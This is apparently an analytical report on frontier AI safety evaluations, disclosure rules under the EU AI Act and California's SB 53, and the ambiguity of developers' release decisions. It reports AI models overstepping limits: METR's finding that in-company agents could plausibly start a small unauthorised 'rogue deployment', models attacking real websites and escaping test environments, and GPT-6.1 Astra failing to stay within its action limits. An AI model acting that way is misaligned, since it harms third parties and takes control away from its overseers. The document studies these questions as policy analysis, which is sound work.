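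Google and xAI now publish more. In November 2025, Google released a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. In its April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reports how often the model responds to adversarial attacks and describes tests for deception, sabotage and overconfidence. It also says an input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

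The timing of Google's safety reporting is still open to dispute. Google made Argon available to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, and Dragan and Popa published Google's account of its safety work on 13 October. If the restricted rollout counts as the release, the account was about two weeks late. Google could reply that giving vetted defenders access is part of a cautious release and that the public needs the report only when it gets the model. Google had also become more open about government testing, and said at launch that it was taking part in the American government's voluntary scheme for access before release.

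### On whose terms evaluators work

Outside evaluators can see things that no published report contains, so their agreement with a developer can be valuable evidence. Its value depends on the evaluators' working conditions, which reports have often left out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, April 2025) proposed that every evaluation report disclose who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also proposed that evaluators justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

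The researchers graded 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, including reports by developers and by outside evaluators. They scored each subject from 0 to 2, judging only how fully the report covered it. A report could get full marks for the item on review by saying there had been none and explaining why. The reports averaged 1.25 on what they tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources, where none got full marks. They averaged 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment, and 17 of the 20 scored zero.

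METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is unusually open about these conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

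The companies had no right to approve the public report, a right that some of METR's earlier agreements had given developers. This made METR more independent, but the new agreements still let the companies influence what readers saw.

| Term of the agreement | Effect on readers |
|---|---|
| A company could leave without any announcement before approving the use of its private information | They can't tell whether another company took part and left |
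| A company could remove or anonymise its private information | METR noted a removal only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| The companies saw a draft one week before the planned publication date | METR made small corrections and additions in response |

Companies' right to leave quietly could bias the results even if METR reported everything it found about those that stayed. If companies with alarming results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will look safer than the industry overall. METR doesn't say that any company left, and its findings about the four named companies don't depend on whether any did.

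Some of METR's own choices also favoured the companies. It set a relatively high bar for challenging removals and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced such decisions, though leaving out weak claims is also normal editing. It stands by its conclusions and says that no removed information was important to them except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, though it has less reason than the companies to hide a problem.

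Money and personal ties create similar pressures. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their products. METR says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. Some people who worked on the evaluation in that report have close personal relationships with AI company staff, and METR shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. It recently adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Better access could make the evaluators' findings more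 informative, but the business arrangement gives readers a reason to ask how freely Accenture can criticise Anthropic.

Strict rules against ties between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosing the ties lets readers decide how much weight to give an evaluator's agreement with a developer.

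Evaluators also have little time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's biology skills. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ultimately got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI abilities, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

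The lack of time mostly weakens clean results, because an evaluator with four days may not have time to try better prompts or tools. Developers who want to use a clean result as reassurance therefore have the most to gain from giving evaluators more time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to outside evaluators. An evaluator that refuses a four-day test may get no access at all, and the developer can release the model anyway. Kokotajlo thinks only a law that requires outside evaluation and sets how extensive it must be would change this.

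## What laws and regulators require developers to say about uncertainty

Until recently, developers decided how much of their evidence to disclose and how to word their doubts. The European Union and California have limited that freedom. The EU requires developers that offer advanced models there to justify their safety conclusions to a regulator, mostly in private. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules.

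### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting.

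The Code is voluntary. Providers can also demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report must include much of what critics found missing from the developers' reports of 2025:

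- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including any safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products
- all test results relevant to the risk, with the elicitation, the scoring method and any human baseline
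- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

For Heron, the developer might write that its justification would fail if someone released a tool that raised the model's hacking score by five points. Reed and colleagues had looked for a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and found none. The second item comes close to such a statement, but it concerns future conditions rather than the original test scores.

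The random samples could reveal problems that a score doesn't show, such as refusals, faulty tools or cheating. But if a fault affected one attempt in five, five random samples would miss it about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more.

A signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead without delay. The AI Office could therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval.

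### Safety margins and acceptable risk

Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages, or a word such as "moderate". Anthropic's "very low" would probably also be acceptable. The Code doesn't assign probabilities to these words, so they are still hard to compare between developers.

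The Code sets more exact requirements for thresholds. It always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a measurable tier might look like. A model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks if, after thorough elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR doesn't recommend this framework or claim that it would reduce risk to an acceptable level. But two evaluators could test a model against this tier and compare their answers more easily than they could with OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems.

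When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin. The margin must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

| Source of uncertainty | Example in the Code | What it could mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| The risk itself | The model's abilities improve after the assessment | A later update adds 5 points to its score |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability | Better tools add 8 points |
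| The safeguards | Users get round them or switch them off | The filter misses one attack request in ten |

The invented example in the right-hand column can be turned into a calculation. Heron's warning line is 60, and chance alone could move its score by about 10 points in either direction. If the developer subtracts 10 points from that line for chance, 8 for better tools and 5 for later updates, Heron would have to score 37 or less to count as below it. A score of 57 would be well inside the 23-point margin.

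Adding all three allowances is cautious, because the three worst cases are unlikely to occur together. Another developer might subtract only 10 points and accept any score up to 50. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, and each developer could argue that its margin is. But their reasons would be in their Model Reports, where the AI Office could challenge them.

Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with identical evidence could make different release decisions and both follow the Code. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because there is no agreed method for calculating these risks and a fixed limit could soon be out of date. The Code partly compensates by requiring a signatory to finalise its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The signatory can revise the framework later but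 has to explain how and why in a change log, which makes it harder to move a threshold quietly after seeing a score.

If the risk isn't acceptable, a signatory has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, then assess the risk again before going ahead. The drafters also recognised the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. This broadly supports precautionary classification, though the Code doesn't specify how likely a danger must be to justify it.

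### Standards for the tests

The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes appendices on how to run the tests. A signatory's tests must be accurate in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The Code's examples of good practice include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. These are only examples, so a signatory could omit confidence intervals if it showed the quality of its tests in another way.

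Testers must elicit at least as much capability from a model as relevant attackers could, and use methods that reduce the risk of the model deliberately underperforming. This is close to the condition that Barnett and Thiergart set for useful misuse tests, and it is just as hard to verify.

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, five times what SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, with two exceptions. One exception is for a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, but that developer must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

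The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The newer model must score no higher than the older one on relevant tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It also must not create any materially different way to cause harm. This is stricter than saying a new model is no more capable "overall", because a model could be weaker on average and still be better at biology. The developer must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

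Uncertainty also affects incident reports. A signatory has five days to make an initial report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It need only find it reasonably likely that the model caused the breach, and it can note that some facts are still missing. But because the five days start only when the developer learns of the model's involvement, the deadline does little to speed up reports when monitoring is poor. Anthropic, for example, found its models' attacks on real websites only after reviewing old records.

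### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

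The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler writes that the companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

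A request must warn the developer that it could be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives developers a new reason to express confidence carefully. If Heron's developer told the AI Office that the model was below the hacking threshold based only on a score of 57, the answer could be misleading. "We cannot rule it out" would be safer, but it could also be misleading if the company had privately concluded that Heron was probably above the threshold. The best protection would be to supply the evidence along with the conclusion.

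In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent questions on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the questions to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer. The AI Office had apparently judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, but that does not show whether their safety conclusions were right.

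*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

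Commission guidelines that METR quotes give some support to a broader reading, because they require a provider to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins at the start of its main training run. A developer could reply that this only matters for models it eventually puts on the market. The dispute matters for pre-deployment evaluations because, on the narrowest reading, a developer might not have to explain to the AI Office what went wrong while testing a model it never released.

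By December 2026, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, though the decision could slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It had imposed no penalty. The AI Office does not appear to have published its own assessment of either company's evaluations, so outsiders don't yet know what safety margin or justification it would accept as adequate.

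### California turns promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

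SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. One clause that METR quotes requires a developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer must also describe its approach to thresholds, but the law doesn't set the thresholds, require a safety margin or specify how confident a developer must be before declaring a model safe.

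Before SB 53, critics could accuse a developer that broke its own safety framework of breaking a voluntary promise. Now, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework is vague, someone has to interpret it before deciding whether the developer complied.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely called a model low-risk and turned out to be wrong would therefore not necessarily have broken the law. The exception does not apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

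New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The shorter deadline gives the state earlier warning, but the first report is likely to contain more guesswork about the cause.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

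OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

Within a week, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the dispute on 10 February. The two sides disagree about when the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

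| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| What follows for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed them before deployment | The High cybersecurity classification alone did not require them |

Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to work for long periods without human help. OpenAI said The Midas Project had misread the framework, but acknowledged the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

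OpenAI's reading makes technical sense. A model that writes attack code on request but can't carry out a long task alone is mainly a misuse risk. Safeguards against misalignment matter more when a model can pursue a harmful plan without anyone directing it. But this doesn't show that the published rule contained the condition.

The timing also supports the critics' case, because OpenAI explained its reading in a document published alongside the model, after it had already decided to release it. Anyone who had tried to apply the framework before then would have had only the ambiguous text. If a developer could decide at launch what each unclear rule means, the framework would do little to constrain it.

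SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Whether OpenAI's explanation was a modification is debatable. OpenAI only explained the autonomy condition if the framework had always contained it, but the explanation removed a protection if the original text applied the safeguards to every model rated High.

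OpenAI said that treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards, so the lack of definitive evidence was no reason to leave any of them out. Calling the treatment a "precaution" therefore doesn't settle the dispute in OpenAI's favour. It is still unresolved which safeguards the High classification activated.

OpenAI's reading also adds another uncertain judgement, about whether a model has long-range autonomy. Suppose Heron is High in cybersecurity and its developer can't tell whether it has that autonomy. The developer could release Heron without the safeguards if they are required only once autonomy has been shown, but not if they are required unless autonomy has been ruled out. A framework needs to specify which rule applies, because developers can't determine that from test results.

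The complaint remains an allegation. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can bring a case for a civil penalty, and a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. No regulator appears to have publicly interpreted the disputed provision or the evaluation behind the release. There is strong evidence that the wording was unclear, since OpenAI said so itself, but much weaker evidence that the company broke the law.

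The case also shows that SB 53 could encourage vaguer frameworks, because a developer that promises specific safeguards at a specific score is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to do what is appropriate. The EU Code discourages vagueness by requiring its signatories to use measurable tiers, and many of the largest developers have to satisfy both sets of rules.

### What regulators can see and the public can't

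The EU and California also differ in who gets the evidence.

| | AI Office, under the Code | Public, under the Code | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Full text, apart from permitted redactions |
| Report on a model | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
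| Why the risk is acceptable | A detailed justification | High-level results and safeguards | No specific requirement |
| Sample answers from tests | At least five from each relevant test | No requirement | No requirement |

California officials receive less information than the AI Office does. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use, usually every three months. The state keeps these summaries out of public records, and SB 53 does not give it the power to require tests of a model.

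If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, according to Mondaq. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Independent tests could show whether a low score came from weak elicitation, which a written report can't fully establish.

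To use these powers well, the AI Office needs people who can judge the evidence. When the Code came out in 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that existing employees were constantly working to urgent deadlines. A panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser now also support the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but outside advisers only partly meet the chairs' request for permanent expertise.

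The AI Office must also keep developers' commercially sensitive information confidential, which makes them more willing to share elicitation methods and details of their safeguards. But the AI Office could then have the evidence to resolve a public dispute and be unable to publish it. If it saw Heron's full results and took no action, outsiders couldn't tell whether it agreed with the developer, still had questions or hadn't finished reviewing them.

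The AI Office could publish its conclusion and general reasons without the sensitive details. For example, it could report that a developer had underestimated the effect of better tools and needed a wider safety margin. Other developers would learn what standard to expect, and critics could compare the regulator's view with the system card.

Members of the public have few formal ways to prompt such a review. The AI Office's complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a system card fits neither category unless they also work with the provider or build on its model.

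## Whether divergent readings make release decisions ambiguous

A regulator with Heron's full results could still disagree with the developer about whether to release the model. They might interpret the evidence or the threshold's wording differently, or agree on the model's classification but disagree about what to do in response.

| Kind of ambiguity | What everyone accepts | What remains open | Example |
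|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The meaning of the threshold | Which classification the results support | Heron scores 57 out of 100, and the interval from 47% to 67% includes the warning line of 60% |
| Wording | The results | Which classification the text requires | Heron can break into small firms but not banks, and the policy refers only to "a company's network" |
| Action | The classification | What the developer should do | Heron is above the threshold, and the policy calls for "appropriate safeguards", which could mean a filter, a list of vetted customers or a delay |

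More testing helps only when the evidence is ambiguous. Ambiguous wording needs a better definition, and ambiguity about what action to take needs a rule linking classifications to decisions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the two sides disagreed about which safeguards a High classification required, so another hacking test would not have resolved the disagreement.

### The argument

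The argument that release decisions are ambiguous has two premises: competent readers draw different conclusions from the same report, and the developer's safety framework has no rule for choosing between them. If both are true, the published evidence doesn't determine whether the developer should release the model.

This argument omits a necessary premise, that at least two of the competing conclusions call for different decisions. If half of Heron's reviewers put it above the threshold and half put it below, but the developer would release it with the same filter either way, their disagreement doesn't affect the release decision.

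Even then, the argument would show only that someone with the public documents couldn't work out what the developer should do, not that a release was wrong or arbitrary.

### Do competent readers disagree?

Readers label risks differently. thezvi was inclined to rate the misalignment risk in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as "medium" instead of "low", although he and Anthropic could have had the same probability in mind. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made good release decisions.

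The report's section on new biological weapons is a better test because Anthropic gave numerical estimates, which thezvi quotes, for three steps towards a catastrophe.

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon | 1–10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone deploys the weapon, deliberately or by accident, within a decade | 5–20% |

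Multiplying the lowest figures gives one chance in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. With ten such groups, the chance per decade would range 400-fold, from one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the overall figures that thezvi cites.

thezvi thinks several of these inputs are too low. He expects large states to try much more often if they believe they can succeed, and he thinks the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides. Raising the highest figure for an attempt from 10% to 50% would by itself raise the top of the range from one in 50 to one in ten. Yet he still considers Anthropic's overall rating, "low, but not negligible", reasonable for now.

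Competent readers disagree about the evidence, and their estimates sometimes differ by large factors. But a broad label can cover differing views, and people who disagree about the numbers may still support the same decision.

### Is there a rule for choosing?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, assigns the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow. If their case depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

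Anthropic's policy is less clear about what would justify a release. Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the danger. It doesn't define how strong the argument must be, and it acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to having a rule for unclear cases. Doubt about whether a model was far enough below a threshold counted in favour of stronger safeguards, as the release of Claude Opus 4 showed.

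So a framework can contain a rule for doubtful cases, which makes the second premise too strong as a claim about all frameworks. The premise fits Anthropic's current policy better than its previous one. Even a precise rule helps readers only if the developer follows it, and thezvi no longer expects developers to follow their thresholds literally. He would expect a company to change the threshold or ignore the result if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as above the threshold even if it was technically below.

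### Three objections

Outside reviewers often criticise a developer's evidence and still accept its conclusion, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed points. But such agreement may rest on evidence outside the published report, as METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research showed. Agreeing that a risk is low is also different from approving a release, which depends on the benefits and the developer's alternatives.

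Precautionary safeguards can make a disputed classification matter less. Anthropic applies the same protections whether or not its models have passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so that dispute has little effect on release. This approach works only if the safeguards are strong enough for the worst plausible reading of the evidence.

By Anthropic's own recommendations, it matters a great deal whether a model has crossed the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic says that the industry would probably need security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, for models above that threshold. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. thezvi notes that the company still protects its model weights at ASL-3 and treats attacks by nation states as out of scope.

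A more general objection is that every decision under uncertainty needs judgement. Doctors approve operations without knowing how they will turn out, and few people consider this a defect in the medical evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who expects test scores alone to determine whether a model should be released.

But developers can exercise judgement within limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that in established risk management, an organisation usually decides what level of risk is acceptable while it is planning, then analyses the risk and compares it with that standard. If a developer picks its standard after seeing the results, outsiders can't easily tell good judgement from an excuse.

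### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In June, it released a later model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" for both models, so the rating doesn't explain the different release decisions.

Hacking ability may explain more of it, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. But the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy don't cover cyberattacks, and thezvi finds it odd that the August Risk Report doesn't include them among its main threats. A reader who applied the published thresholds could not have predicted either decision.

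The June release fits both common readings of this sequence. One is that Anthropic held back a dangerous model until it had better safeguards for the next one. The other is that the delay was marketing, because calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises its power.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed the Mythos delay and the company's strict biology filters among its costly decisions in favour of safety, and acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. thezvi doesn't believe that any of them was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases.

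The filters are better evidence of caution than the delay, because a delay attracts publicity, while a filter that blocks harmless biology questions keeps annoying customers after the publicity fades. Evidence that Anthropic stated in April what safeguards it needed and met that standard by June would be stronger still. Anthropic's motive doesn't determine whether the decision was right, since a delay that helps sales can also prevent harm.

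### Model 2

Anthropic's August Risk Report also covers Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company said it had no current plans to release the model externally. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

Anthropic gave an ordinary research reason for not releasing Model 2 and didn't say it was too dangerous. Other explanations are guesses. thezvi suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous, or that Anthropic may fear its release would help competitors advance. He adds that the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 is a reason to hold such a model back. The same Axios article mentioned OpenAI's decision to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, which could lead readers to assume Anthropic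 had a similar reason.

The evidence about Model 2's abilities is ambiguous too. On Anthropic's general capability index, it is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would mean a model could fully substitute for its research staff, and Model 2 closed about a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that score. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements.

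Anthropic has kept Model 2 internal, but its staff use it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. The company first deployed it in parts of the business with better controls, after a much shorter review than the one for a full Risk Report. According to thezvi, most or all of the evidence in such early reviews comes from older checkpoints. The decision to use a model internally can therefore rest on weaker evidence than a later decision to release it.

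### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people had set on its actions.

This standard concerns a model's propensities, while OpenAI's framework classifies abilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical classification, then held back the successor because of how it behaved. Someone who knew only the capability classifications might well have expected OpenAI to hold back GPT-6 Astra and release the successor.

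The word "reliably" also leaves the standard undefined. A model that stays within its limits in 99.9% of tasks will still exceed them 1,000 times in a million tasks. That rate might be tolerable if the model only reads an extra file, but not if it attacks another company's network. To judge OpenAI's decision, outsiders would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope, what it did, and what rate the company would have accepted. The cancellation alone doesn't provide those details, even if it was plainly the cautious choice.

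### When the policy changes

Release decisions are harder to predict when the rules change between models. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy five times between February and July 2026, and the biggest change was to its commitment to pause.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent.

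Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

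The remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. They would apply to Heron if it crossed that threshold and its developer followed version 3.4.

| Situation | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| The developer has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
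| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Heron's protections are at least as good |
| Competitors are close behind and some have weak safeguards | No required delay, though the developer may still choose one |
| The developer can't tell which situation applies | Use its best judgement |

The same test results could therefore lead to different decisions depending on competitors' unreleased models, which readers of a system card can't see. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack this information too. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. This permits caution but doesn't help anyone predict when the company will pause.

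thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He still thought it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to break it later, or to change the policy quietly just before a release. After the August report, he added that Anthropic should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular case shouldn't count. He accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, since rules that could never become more lenient could never be strict in the first place. But he wants much stronger reasons for changing them when a release is pending.

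### "Revision" or "clarification"?

Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May. The earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. The new version concerns replacing a world-leading specialist.

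Anthropic wrote in its change log that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the danger more closely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the same change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also hold for the new one.

That may be true, but the change could still do harm. If the new threshold is harder to reach, every model below the old one is also below the new one. The change matters if some future model would have crossed the old threshold but won't cross the new one. Suppose Heron cut the time that a moderately resourced team needed from five years to one, but the team still needed its specialist. Heron could plausibly have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't cross the new one.

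thezvi makes a similar objection. He considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. Anthropic can reply that the old wording was too vague to apply consistently. The new wording probably does reduce disagreement about what the threshold means, but it may achieve this by leaving out some ways a model could help.

### One threshold, two answers

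Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic clarified in July that AI tools which merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere don't count.

Suppose effective computing power used to grow ninefold each year, and would now grow only threefold without help from AI. If AI tools restored the ninefold growth, they would have doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold increases make a ninefold increase. But the threshold requires double the earlier rate, which would be 81-fold growth, so Anthropic wouldn't have met it. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and steady growth may continue without leading to that. Someone who worries that society already can't keep up with progress might set the threshold elsewhere.

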